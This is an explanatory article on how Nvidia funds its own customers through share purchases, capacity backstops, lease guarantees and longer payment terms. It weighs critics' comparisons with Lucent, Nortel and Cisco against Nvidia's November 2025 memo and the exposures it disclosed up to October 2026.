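# The debate over Nvidia's financing of its own customers

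## How Nvidia funds its customers, and what Lucent and Nortel did

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips, and increasingly the complete computing systems, that most large AI models run on. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. It owns shares in some of its customers and has promised to cover certain rents and contracts for others. Since 2025, investors have argued about whether these arrangements inflate demand for its chips.

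The debate intensified on September 22, 2025, when Nvidia (2025) and OpenAI (2025), the AI laboratory behind ChatGPT, announced a letter of intent. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (the industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw), and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt went into service. The money would have come in ten increments of $10 billion, according to European Business Magazine's *Nvidia Ditches $100bn OpenAI Deal for $30bn Bet*. The first would have been due when the first gigawatt was running, which the two companies expected in the second half of 2026.

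The letter never became a contract. Roytburg (2025) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, told investors in December 2025 that the deal was still at the letter-of-intent stage. On February 1, 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider funding rounds one at a time (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would instead invest $30 billion in a round valuing OpenAI at about $730 billion before the new money. Nvidia warned in its annual filing of February 25 that the deal might not close, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) noted. OpenAI announced the round two days later.

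The new investment had no deployment milestones, according to AIBars' *Nvidia Abandons Milestone-Linked Deal, Bets $30 Billion Directly on OpenAI Equity*, so the revision removed the formal link between the money and the chips. OpenAI still planned to spend much of the money on Nvidia hardware, European Business Magazine reported.

On November 18, 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the laboratory that develops the Claude models. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nvidia said Anthropic was scaling Claude on Azure, which uses Nvidia systems for the work. Money can therefore pass from Nvidia to Anthropic to Microsoft and back to Nvidia, even if Anthropic buys no chips itself.

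Elon Musk's AI laboratory, xAI, announced a $20 billion funding round in January 2026 with Nvidia among the investors. According to press reports in October 2025, Nvidia would invest up to $2 billion. Under the reported plan, a separate company would borrow much of the money, buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for five years, so that the lenders would have a claim on the chips.

CoreWeave is the best known of the neoclouds, newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Neoclouds buy those chips largely with debt (Dina, 2026, *Huang*). Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in 2023, bought $250 million of its shares when it went public in March 2025, and bought another $2 billion in January 2026.

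### Circular financing and vendor financing

In circular financing, a supplier's money or credit goes to a customer that then spends on the supplier's products, directly or through another company. Vendor financing is credit, such as loans or deferred payment, that a supplier gives customers so they can buy its products. Neither term implies fraud, and carmakers routinely offer vendor financing through their lending arms. Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares can be circular without being vendor financing, because OpenAI never has to pay the money back.

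As a simplified example of the supplier's risk, suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of a laboratory's shares and the laboratory spends all of the money on Nvidia systems. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so the systems cost it roughly $2.5 billion to make, and it reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. If the laboratory then collapses and the shares become worthless, Nvidia has to write off the $10 billion it paid for them. The write-down wipes out the profit and leaves Nvidia with an overall loss of $2.5 billion, equal to the cost of making the systems, before tax and other expenses.

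That understates the danger. Nvidia reported in the summer of 2026 that some chips were scarce, and in a shortage another buyer might have paid full price for the same systems. The sale also raises operating profit immediately, while a loss on the shares may come years later and appear on a different line of the accounts. Investors who value Nvidia on the early sales could be paying for income that does not last.

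### Four forms of support

Nvidia supports its customers in four main ways, which differ in when Nvidia pays and what would cause it to lose the money.

| Form | Whom Nvidia pays, and when | What Nvidia can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The customer, in cash, when Nvidia invests | Up to the whole price of the shares |
| Capacity backstop | The cloud company, in rent, while capacity stands unsold | Rent on computing it may not need, until the contract ends |
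| Guarantee | A landlord or lender, after a customer or partner defaults | The payments it covers, up to a cap, less any collateral |
| Longer payment terms | Nobody: the customer pays Nvidia later | The unpaid invoice, less whatever Nvidia recovers |

Buying shares is the only one of the four methods that gives the customer cash at the start, and the only one with a large upside for Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia bought $17.5 billion of private securities in the fiscal year to January 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before.

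A capacity backstop is Nvidia's promise to rent computing capacity that a cloud company cannot sell to others. Because a shortage of customers triggers the promise, Nvidia may have to pay even while the cloud company is solvent. Nvidia (2026) disclosed newer agreements in its filing for the July quarter. These typically last six years and let the cloud company withdraw the capacity from Nvidia whenever it finds a customer who will pay more. In effect, the cloud company has an option to sell computing to Nvidia at an agreed price. In return, Nvidia may receive part of what other customers pay.

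In a guarantee, Nvidia promises to pay a lender or landlord, up to a cap, if a customer or partner defaults. Nvidia's maximum exposure from guaranteeing neoclouds' data-center leases was $3.5 billion in July 2026. That exposure shrinks as the tenants pay their rent over five to seven years, and the tenants had also placed $712 million in escrow. Nvidia records these guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the chance of a default. It judged their fair value insignificant, so the amount on its balance sheet can be much smaller than the amount it might have to pay. A guarantee for an OpenAI site in Ohio, signed in August 2026, has a cap of $105 billion.

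Longer payment terms come closest to ordinary vendor financing. Nvidia usually requires payment shortly after delivery, but it has given some customers between 90 days and a year to pay. Nvidia says these customers are investment grade, meaning that rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. Critics worry more about less creditworthy borrowers.

Nvidia says it provides the other support because neoclouds and AI laboratories have plenty of demand for computing but cannot obtain long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing on their own. These customers are also the most vulnerable to a slump. If AI spending fell sharply, share prices would drop, clouds would have empty capacity and tenants would miss payments while Nvidia's own sales were falling. The four forms of support spread Nvidia's exposure over different contracts but give it little protection against a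 general downturn.

### One loop, followed through CoreWeave

The CoreWeave loop starts with the $2 billion in cash that Nvidia spent on CoreWeave shares in January 2026. Lenders typically will not finance a chip purchase in full, and such equity helps neoclouds cover the rest, as Parekh explains in *AI* (2026).

CoreWeave then borrows heavily from outside lenders. In May 2024, for instance, it raised a $7.5 billion loan led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. Lenders' terms vary, but if they put up 80 percent of the purchase price, $2 billion of equity would support $10 billion of purchases, with lenders supplying the other $8 billion.

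CoreWeave then spends the combined sum on Nvidia systems and on the buildings and power to run them. Nvidia therefore receives the lenders' cash and gets back some of the cash it supplied.

Rent is the second point where outside money comes in. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI total about $22.4 billion, and Meta and Microsoft are also customers, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Deal Gives CoreWeave a $6.3 Billion Utilization Backstop Through 2032*. Meta, which committed roughly another $21 billion in March 2026, earns its money mainly from advertising and does not need Nvidia's help to pay. OpenAI's rent is harder to classify because the money comes partly from its users and partly from investors, including Nvidia.

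CoreWeave disclosed in a regulatory filing of September 15, 2025 that Nvidia had placed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Under this backstop, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused through April 2032. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025), Nvidia said the agreement ensures that computing capacity will be in place when it is needed. If spread evenly, the order comes to a little under $1 billion a year. CoreWeave's contracted backlog in mid-2025 was $30.1 billion, almost five times the order's initial value.

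The backstop costs Nvidia nothing if CoreWeave sells all its capacity, but it helps CoreWeave from the day it is signed. As Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion* points out, CoreWeave can finance construction earlier because Nvidia has taken on some of the risk that the data centers will sit empty.

Lenders and outside tenants supply far more of the money than Nvidia does, so measured in dollars, the loop is mostly not circular. But those totals don't capture Nvidia's influence on lending. Lenders consider the borrower's equity and any buyer of last resort when they decide how much to lend and at what rate. People outside the negotiations can't easily measure how much smaller CoreWeave's orders would have been without Nvidia.

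### Lucent, Nortel and Winstar

Critics of these deals, including the investor Michael Burry, compared Nvidia to the companies that sold telephone and internet equipment in the late 1990s. Congress had opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, and new carriers were building networks well before they had enough subscribers to use them. Lucent, the equipment business that AT&T spun off with Bell Labs that year, and its Canadian rival Nortel both sold to these carriers. Many of the carriers had little cash, so suppliers competed on credit as well as price. Lucent often had to provide or arrange long-term financing to bid for or win a contract, according to *Lucent Technologies Research Report*.

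By the end of its fiscal year in September 2000, Lucent had committed to about $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees for customers, or about 24 percent of that year's revenue of nearly $34 billion. Accounts of the period usually put Nortel's commitments at about $3.1 billion, or about 10 percent of its 2000 revenue of roughly $30 billion. Customers had not drawn the full amounts, and the percentages compare commitments that could last for years with a single year's sales.

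The most notorious case was Winstar, which sold internet and telephone service to offices over rooftop radio links. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's own equipment and services. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance it more money. That December another carrier, IDT, bought its main assets for about $42 million.

The loans had also given Lucent power over Winstar. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar into buying equipment long before Winstar needed it, to help Lucent meet its revenue targets. An appeals court upheld the judgment against Lucent in 2009.

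Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer financing in fiscal 2001 and another $1.3 billion in fiscal 2002, mostly for loans and commitments it had made in earlier years. It later recovered a little of this. The provisions equaled about an eighth of its net losses for the two years, which came to $28 billion based on figures in the Associated Press' *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002). Restructuring and asset write-downs cost far more than the provisions, at $12.5 billion over the same two years.

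Lucent's lending is a separate matter from its accounting. In May 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, accused Lucent of improperly booking about $1.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000. It said that, because employees had made side agreements and granted credits and other incentives, Lucent should not yet have counted the sales. Lucent paid a $25 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the charges. The two matters overlap, since one of the disputed transactions was a software sale to Winstar. But lending to a weak customer was legal, and most of Lucent's bad loans would have gone bad even if its bookkeeping had been flawless. Comparing Nvidia's financing with Lucent's lending therefore does not imply that Nvidia's accounts are false.

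Lucent's revenue fell from about $38 billion in fiscal 1999 to $12.3 billion in fiscal 2002. Part of the drop came from spinning off Avaya and Agere, but revenue fell 42 percent in the last year alone, from $21.3 billion. Nortel's revenue fell by almost two-thirds, from roughly $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002, even though it had promised less than half as much credit as Lucent relative to its sales. Two companies are too few to be sure, but their figures suggest that the collapse in carriers' spending caused most of the harm. Supplier credit had helped the carriers overbuild, and it left Lucent with bad loans just as the orders stopped.

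## The critics' case and Nvidia's reply in November 2025

On November 19, 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the three months to October 26, up 62 percent from a year earlier. Over the following weekend it sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo defending its accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025). The first critic the memo listed was Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash. The research firm Bernstein published the full text a few days later, The American Bazaar reported.

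Three critics made different accusations. Shanaka Anslem Perera, the head of a pet-relocation company who writes on the newsletter site Substack, alleged accounting fraud. Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) known for predicting the collapse of the energy company Enron, objected that Nvidia was giving money to loss-making companies so they would order its chips. Burry, who had also bet against Nvidia, argued that suppliers were funding their own customers, that the customers were depreciating chips too slowly, and that Nvidia's stock-based pay cost shareholders more than the company reported.

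Press coverage often merged the three. Heise's *Unlike Enron*, for instance, reported that Burry had compared Nvidia's business to one of the biggest frauds in American history. Burry replied to the memo, "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco."

### The $610 billion fraud claim

Perera's essay, *The Algorithm That Detected a $610 Billion Fraud*, claimed that trading algorithms took only 18 hours to discover that Nvidia's customers were not paying for chips they had already received. The $610 billion was the supposed size of a financing loop across the AI industry, more than four times the $147.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia had reported for the first nine months of its fiscal year. The essay compared Nvidia's situation to those of Enron, Lucent and the telephone company WorldCom, which had inflated its profits by booking everyday expenses as long-term investments.

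Its best evidence was Nvidia's inventory, which had risen 32 percent in one quarter, to $19.8 billion. A company that can't make chips fast enough would not normally have unsold ones piling up. Nvidia replied that inventory includes raw materials and half-finished products, and that manufacturers stock up before a product launch. Nvidia's revenue kept growing, which has supported this explanation. Even Burry, reviewing Nvidia's accounts the next spring, wrote that inventory "does not stand out" (Burry (2026), in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III*).

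The essay also got basic facts wrong. In *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, Zitron found that the essay attributed remarks about Nvidia to the distributor Arrow Electronics that Arrow never made, and that it said inventory fell in a quarter when it rose. Zitron, one of the AI industry's harshest critics, had no reason to protect Nvidia.

Nvidia rejected the comparison to Enron, writing in the memo that it "does not use Special Purpose Entities to hide debt and inflate revenue." Enron had sold assets to outside entities, some of them run by its own finance chief, to create profits and hide debt. Nvidia said it neither controlled the companies it invested in nor provided most of their financing. Some summaries overstated this denial. MEXC's *Nvidia denies Michael Burry's fraud and depreciation claims* (2025) reports that Nvidia said it does not use special-purpose vehicles at all, which is hard to reconcile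 with the reported plan for a separate company to finance xAI's chips. The memo's actual wording is consistent with that plan, because lenders and investors knew about the debt and Nvidia was to be only one of the backers.

The memo conceded only that Nvidia's newest chips, called Blackwell, had lower gross margins and higher warranty costs than earlier models because they were more complex. Nvidia's gross margin had fallen from 74.6 percent to 73.4 percent in a year, according to its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*. That drop is worth about $0.7 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion, but it is unrelated to whether customers were paying.

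### What the 53-day figure can show

Nvidia's main evidence that customers were paying was its days sales outstanding (DSO), the average number of days a company waits for its money. The calculation divides receivables, meaning what customers still owe, by the period's revenue and multiplies the result by the number of days in the period:

DSO = $33.4 billion ÷ $57.0 billion × 91 days ≈ 53 days

The figure had been 54 days a quarter earlier, so receivables had grown slightly more slowly than sales. If customers had stopped paying, the figure would have jumped. Perera's essay put Lucent's peak at 64 days, so Nvidia was well below the essay's benchmark for trouble.

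Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* took Nvidia's DSO of 53 days to mean that customers pay within 53 days, but DSO is only an average. It would also be about 53 if customers responsible for 80 percent of sales paid in 44 days and the rest took 90.

DSO can also miss long-term loans, because a debt due in more than a year may appear elsewhere on the balance sheet. The memo addressed most of this problem by saying that Nvidia would record any such receivable under long-term "other assets," and that the $632 million "Other" balance there contained none. Zitron pointed to another sentence, "We do not disclose any vendor financing arrangements," and noted that a company can have arrangements it doesn't disclose. The sentence allows that reading, but loans large enough to drive Nvidia's growth would have been very hard to leave out of its accounts.

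Nvidia's disclosed exposure was much smaller relative to revenue than that of Lucent, whose customer loans and guarantees had reached about 24 percent of a year's revenue. Nvidia had disclosed one guarantee, with $470 million in escrow against a maximum exposure of $860 million, or about 0.6 percent of nine months' revenue. Adding the $6.3 billion CoreWeave backstop brings the total to just under 5 percent of nine months' revenue.

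Cash flow was less flattering, though not alarming. The memo said that free cash flow, the cash left after investment in buildings and equipment, had averaged close to 98 percent of net income since fiscal 2018. In the October quarter it was $22.1 billion against net income of $31.9 billion, or 69 percent. Fast growth tends to lower this ratio because a company pays for parts and ships products before its customers pay.

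These figures count against the charge that Nvidia was lending buyers the money for its chips, but they do not show where the buyers got their cash. If an AI laboratory sold Nvidia $10 billion of new shares and used the money a month later to pay a $10 billion invoice for chips, its prompt payment would improve Nvidia's DSO. A supplier could therefore have an excellent collection record because it funds its customers by buying their shares.

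### Chanos and the loss-making buyers

Chanos objected to the source of that cash. After the memo came out, he told Yahoo Finance that Nvidia was "putting money into money-losing companies" to generate chip orders. He thought the comparison with Lucent was apt even though Nvidia was buying shares rather than making loans.

Nvidia replied in the memo that the sums were small. It had made about $3.7 billion of strategic investments in the October quarter and $4.7 billion in the year to date, equal to 6.5 percent and 3.2 percent of revenue respectively. It added that the companies it backed raised most of their capital from other investors and earned most of their revenue from outside customers, according to Carroll's account of the memo in *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry on why he's short-selling Nvidia stock*.

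Even if every dollar of that investment had come straight back as chip orders, more than 90% of the quarter's revenue would still have come from elsewhere. This is a strong reply to the claim that Nvidia was simply buying its own products, but it is weaker against Chanos's argument, for several reasons.

Borrowing is one reason the investments' share of revenue can understate their effect on orders. If lenders put up 80 percent of the purchase price, as in the earlier CoreWeave illustration, $3.7 billion of equity could support $18.5 billion of purchases, or about a third of the quarter's revenue. That is an upper limit, and the true figure is almost certainly far lower. Not all of the money went to companies that buy chips with debt, part of those companies' spending goes on buildings and power, and other investors might have supplied the equity if Nvidia had not.

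The figures also covered only money Nvidia had already paid, so they left out the $10 billion it had just promised Anthropic and the $100 billion in its letter of intent with OpenAI. Analysts had estimated that the OpenAI project could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue, Roytburg reported, so the investment would have equaled about a fifth of the sales. Nvidia was entitled to exclude a deal it had not signed, but that deal had set off the argument, and the small percentages were a poor guide to how much Nvidia would go on to invest. By the end of January, Nvidia's purchases of private securities for the fiscal year had reached $17.5 billion, according to Bloomberg.

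Share purchases also exclude the rent Nvidia pays cloud companies for computing. Its commitments under multi-year cloud contracts more than doubled in the October quarter, from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion. Nvidia said it needed the computing for its own research and for DGX Cloud, a service it sells to others. That may well be true, but cloud companies are also the main buyers of its chips, and a long contract with Nvidia makes it easier for them to borrow.

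The memo's assurance that Nvidia checks its customers' credit strictly does not settle the matter either. A credit check can establish that a customer will pay this quarter's invoice, but Chanos was worried about whether loss-making companies would keep ordering. CoreWeave, for example, had lost $110 million on revenue of $1.36 billion in its latest quarter. Chanos called the layers of debt on top of such companies "the real Achilles heel" of the AI market, and warned that buyers might cancel orders in 2027 or 2028 if they had more capacity than they needed.

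Chanos did not show that Nvidia invested in order to get orders. Nvidia described demand at the time as "off the charts," and a company with more buyers than chips has little need to pay for customers. Nvidia might have other reasons to support its customers, such as keeping young laboratories on its technology or reducing its dependence on a few hyperscalers. Those motives are compatible with circular financing, but they make a collapse in orders less likely than if demand depended entirely on Nvidia's money.

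### Burry's comparison with Cisco

Burry argued that Nvidia was now in the position Cisco had held during the internet boom of the 1990s. Cisco was a real, profitable business that sold much of the boom's networking equipment, yet its shares lost almost 90 percent of their value when the boom ended. Burry wrote, as quoted by Nenni in *Nvidia name-checks Michael Burry in secret memo*, that telecom companies had laid fiber-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and that less than 5 percent of American fiber capacity was in use in the early 2000s. He expected the hyperscalers to make a similar mistake with nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure over three years.

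Much of the memo did not address this. Accurate accounts can show that customers bought and paid for the chips, but not that those customers will find enough users for them. Burry complained that the memo contained "one straw man after another," according to Briefly's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'*.

Burry bears some of the blame for the confusion. A few days before the memo, he had posted on X that Nvidia was among several AI companies with "suspicious revenue recognition" because of investments in customers. This accusation about accounting goes further than the comparison with Cisco. Under American accounting rules, a payment to a customer generally reduces revenue, like a discount, unless the supplier receives something of equal value in return. Shares bought at a fair price meet that test. To support the accusation, Burry would have had to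 show that Nvidia overpaid for its stakes or that the chip sales were not genuine, and the circular path of the money does not establish either.

### How long the chips last

Burry's most detailed argument concerned depreciation, the practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years in which a company expects to use it. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips. If it depreciates them over three years, it records a cost of $20 billion a year. Over six years, the annual cost is $10 billion, so the company's pre-tax profit is $10 billion higher in each of the first three years and $10 billion lower in each of the next three. But if the chips become nearly worthless after three years, the company has overstated its early profits and has to write off the remaining $30 billion.

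Burry thought the hyperscalers were doing this on a vast scale. Nvidia was releasing new products every two or three years, while its customers were assuming the old ones would stay useful for longer. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that Oracle and Meta might overstate their earnings by more than 20 percent by 2028. The practice would make Nvidia's customers look more profitable, and so make it easier for them to justify buying more chips, though it would not falsify Nvidia's own books.

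Nvidia replied that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long the chips remain useful. Its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still running at high utilization. Burry answered that he was worried about newer chips, not old ones. He expected the newer chips to become obsolete between 2026 and 2028, according to Sirota's *Strawman scarecrow burned*. Burry also cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said he slowed construction to avoid building too many data centers around a single generation of chips.

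High utilization alone doesn't show that an old chip is still valuable, since its owner can keep it busy by renting it out cheaply. Rental prices are better evidence, and figures in Zitron's essay support Nvidia's case, although Zitron used them to argue the opposite. An A100 rented for an average of 99 cents an hour in late 2025, or about $8,700 a year if used constantly. A server with eight A100s had cost $199,000 at launch, or about $24,900 per chip, so a chip roughly five years old could still earn about a third of its purchase price every year before power, staff and building costs. Those earnings are hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years. It is less certain that Blackwell will age as well, because Nvidia has promised a new generation every year and newer systems need much more power and cooling.

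### Stock pay and buybacks

Burry's remaining complaint was about stock pay. Nvidia pays its employees partly in shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stakes in the company, and then spends cash buying shares back. Burry argued that much of this spending merely offset the new shares. He calculated that stock pay and buybacks together had halved the earnings that really belonged to shareholders, according to AllMind's *Nvidia just clapped back at Michael Burry. Read the chip titan's response*.

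In the memo, Nvidia corrected Burry's figure for share buybacks since 2018 from $112.5 billion to $91 billion, saying he appeared to have included taxes on employees' stock awards. When an award falls due, a company can hold back some of the shares and pay the employee's tax bill in cash. Nvidia was right that this is not a buyback, but it still uses the company's cash and reduces the number of new shares, so there is a case for counting the $21.5 billion difference as a cost of stock pay.

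The two sides also measured stock pay differently. Nvidia's reported stock-pay expense for the October quarter was about $1.7 billion, or 5 percent of net income. Accounting rules base that expense on the share price when the company grants the award. If the price then rises tenfold, buying back the same number of shares costs ten times as much. Nvidia argued that a rising share price does not make the original grants excessive, which is reasonable, since shareholders gained from the same rise. The dispute is about how Nvidia divides its profits between employees and shareholders, so it has no bearing on whether Nvidia funds its own customers.

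### The analysts in between

Simon Leopold, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, rejected the talk of fraud and considered Nvidia's AI investments an appropriate use of its cash. The fund manager Janus Henderson compared the investments with Nvidia's $22 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter and its more than $50 billion of net cash. These are good reasons to think that Nvidia could survive losses on its stakes, but they don't show how much of its revenue would disappear if the companies it had backed ran out of money.

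Others accepted that the deals were legal but still disliked them. Lopatto (2025), in *Nvidia's 'I'm Not Enron' memo has people asking a lot of questions*, suggested thinking of neoclouds metaphorically as Nvidia's special-purpose vehicles, because they borrow heavily to buy its chips. The analyst Gil Luria told Lopatto that this was "not healthy behavior" but that any investor could see it. The metaphor is limited because neoclouds have their own shareholders and managers, as TechSpot pointed out, and they owe their debts themselves, not Nvidia.

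Stacy Rasgon, who covers Nvidia at Bernstein, had said in September that the OpenAI deal would help get data centers built but would also fuel concerns about circularity. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* also took a middle position, calling the deals circular and worth watching but not yet alarming. It noted that OpenAI appeared to have no obligation to spend Nvidia's money on AI equipment. Even if OpenAI spent that money on salaries, though, it would have more of its other money left for chips.

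Morningstar worried most that Nvidia might one day use its influence to push chips onto a customer to meet a quarterly sales target, much as Lucent had done with Winstar. It saw no sign of this and thought the CoreWeave backstop would discourage Nvidia from doing so, since Nvidia would have to rent any capacity that CoreWeave could not fill. The deterrent is weaker in the short run because Nvidia records the revenue from a chip when it ships, but would pay rent on unused capacity over the years to April 2032.

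## What Nvidia has taken on since the memo

Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year after the memo, and its support for customers grew much faster. The table compares the figures in the memo's defense of Nvidia with later ones.

| Measure | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days sales outstanding | 53 days | 60 days (July) |
| Free cash flow as a share of quarterly net income | 69 percent | 36 percent (July) |
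| Investments as a share of quarterly revenue | 6.5 percent | 14 percent (July) |
| Maximum exposure under guarantees | $0.9 billion | $118 billion (October) |

These figures weaken the memo's argument that Nvidia's support for its customers was too small to matter, but they don't support the claim of fraud.

### Up to a year to pay

Nvidia's annual report of February 2026 reportedly said that customers had asked the company for financing and that it had provided none. That statement was out of date by August, when Nvidia was disclosing a form of vendor financing, payment terms of 90 days to a year, for some investment-grade customers with large data centers to build.

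Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows days sales outstanding (DSO) rising from 45 days in April to 60 days in July, with receivables of $63.1 billion on quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion. Nvidia attributed the increase to longer payment terms. At 45 days, customers would have owed about $47.6 billion, so the increase amounts to roughly $15.5 billion of extra credit, or about 4 percent of a year's sales at the July quarter's pace.

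Nvidia will probably lose little of this money because, unlike many of Lucent's borrowers, these customers have good credit ratings. But five direct customers, a group that includes server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies, owed 70 percent of the receivables in July.

The longer terms also mean that Nvidia receives cash later. Free cash flow in the July quarter was $21.3 billion, or 36 percent of net income, compared with the average of nearly 98 percent cited in the memo. That quarter's ratio exaggerates the decline because Nvidia paid more tax than usual and its net income included $7.8 billion of gains on shares. Over the first half of fiscal 2027, the ratio was 59 percent.

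### The memo's investment test, repeated

The memo compared Nvidia's strategic investments with its revenue. The closest equivalent in the later filings is the net amount Nvidia added to its holdings in private companies, which was $17.9 billion in the April quarter (22 percent of revenue) and $13.1 billion in the July quarter (14 percent).

Some of those companies may not buy chips, and Nvidia does not list customers separately. The broadest measure, Nvidia's total equity purchases, has the same problem. Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of equity in the half-year, equal to 24 percent of revenue, and that total included shares in public companies.

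Kress told analysts on August 26 that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI laboratories (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Nvidia's private portfolio was worth $3.8 billion in July 2025, so it invested nearly all of that money later. The nearly $50 billion equals about 16 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the twelve months after July 2025, although it may include some money that Nvidia had promised but not yet paid.

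On each of these measures, the share is at least twice the memo's 6.5 percent. But even if the laboratories had spent every dollar of the investment on Nvidia chips, about 84 percent of Nvidia's revenue would still have come from elsewhere. As with CoreWeave, borrowing could increase orders by more than the amount invested.

Kress called the $50 billion a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period. She did not define the period, and her description seems generous given the company's recent spending. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent 61 percent of its free cash flow on equity purchases of all kinds.

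### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest promise is to cover part of what OpenAI owes for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, if OpenAI defaults. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is to supply the land, power and buildings. An affiliate of OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity from SB Energy for 20 years.

Nvidia did not name the project's lenders in its August filing. Developers commonly borrow against the rent they expect to collect, and a lender might hesitate to rely on 20 years of rent from a young company without an investment-grade rating. Nvidia's backing of the lease makes the rent much better security for a loan.

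SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, with the first due in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that phase starts, so Nvidia should owe nothing on a building that SB Energy never finishes. The cap across all nine phases is $105 billion. Nvidia's exposure will grow as phases open and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent on the earlier ones, so it may never reach the full cap.

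If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to cover defined portions of the rent and power bills. It could take over the lease, require the landlord to look for another tenant or begin a sale. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise would be worth least after a default, when Nvidia would need it. A guarantee ends when the lease does, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

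In return, the campus will house only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment installed there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 72 percent, the low end of its forecast for fiscal 2028, Nvidia would earn $108 billion to $144 billion in gross profit per generation, more than it could lose on the guarantee.

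The comparison makes the deal look somewhat better than it is. The guarantee covers rent and power, so OpenAI or its partners still have to raise the money for the chips. And if OpenAI could not pay its rent, it would be unlikely to buy the next generation of systems, so Nvidia could owe money on the site after losing the sales that had justified the risk.

The agreement replaced an earlier $250 billion plan, but Nvidia's support may still grow. Nvidia has an option to back another 3.8 gigawatts at the same campus, which would add about $94 billion to the cap at the same rate per gigawatt. Kress also said Nvidia would provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for another leading laboratory, which she did not name.

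### The position in October 2026

By October 25, the most Nvidia could owe under its guarantees had reached $118 billion, though it had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Of that maximum, $105 billion is for OpenAI's site and about $13 billion is for other partners, up from $3.5 billion for other partners in July.

The $118 billion is about a third of Nvidia's revenue over the previous four quarters, a larger share than Lucent's 24 percent in 2000. Without the $105 billion Ohio guarantee, the share is less than 4 percent. Whether Nvidia now looks worse than Lucent therefore depends on how much weight to give that one guarantee, which covers 20 years and has not yet taken effect. If the whole $105 billion came due evenly over that period, Nvidia would owe a little over $5 billion a year, which it could easily afford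 at its present earnings.

Nvidia also had $102 billion of data center lease and cloud commitments in October, including some for its own engineers' use. In July, it had committed $54 billion to computing and data centers for its own research and engineering, and $56 billion to arrangements that help customers.

Nvidia had promised up to $36 billion of the $56 billion for capacity that neoclouds might fail to sell, nearly six times the initial value of the CoreWeave backstop. The other $20 billion was for data center leases of about 15 years that Nvidia had signed itself and expected to transfer to other companies. If finding them takes longer than planned, Nvidia will have to pay the rent in the meantime.

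Some widely reported totals are larger because they cover more. The $540 billion in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) includes Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers, which do not finance customers. The $170 billion in The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* appears to include the guarantee for OpenAI, which is not a neocloud, because the other guarantees, backstops and leases for customers in the July filing came to about $60 billion. *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* also describes the company as "something of a central bank" for businesses outside the technology giants, though unlike a central bank, Nvidia cannot create money in a crisis.

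Nvidia has since described stricter conditions for its support. Kress said in November that the support would apply only once financing, land, power and computing equipment purchases were under way. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) connects these conditions to the Ohio guarantee, and *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) describes Nvidia as tightening its terms for neoclouds.

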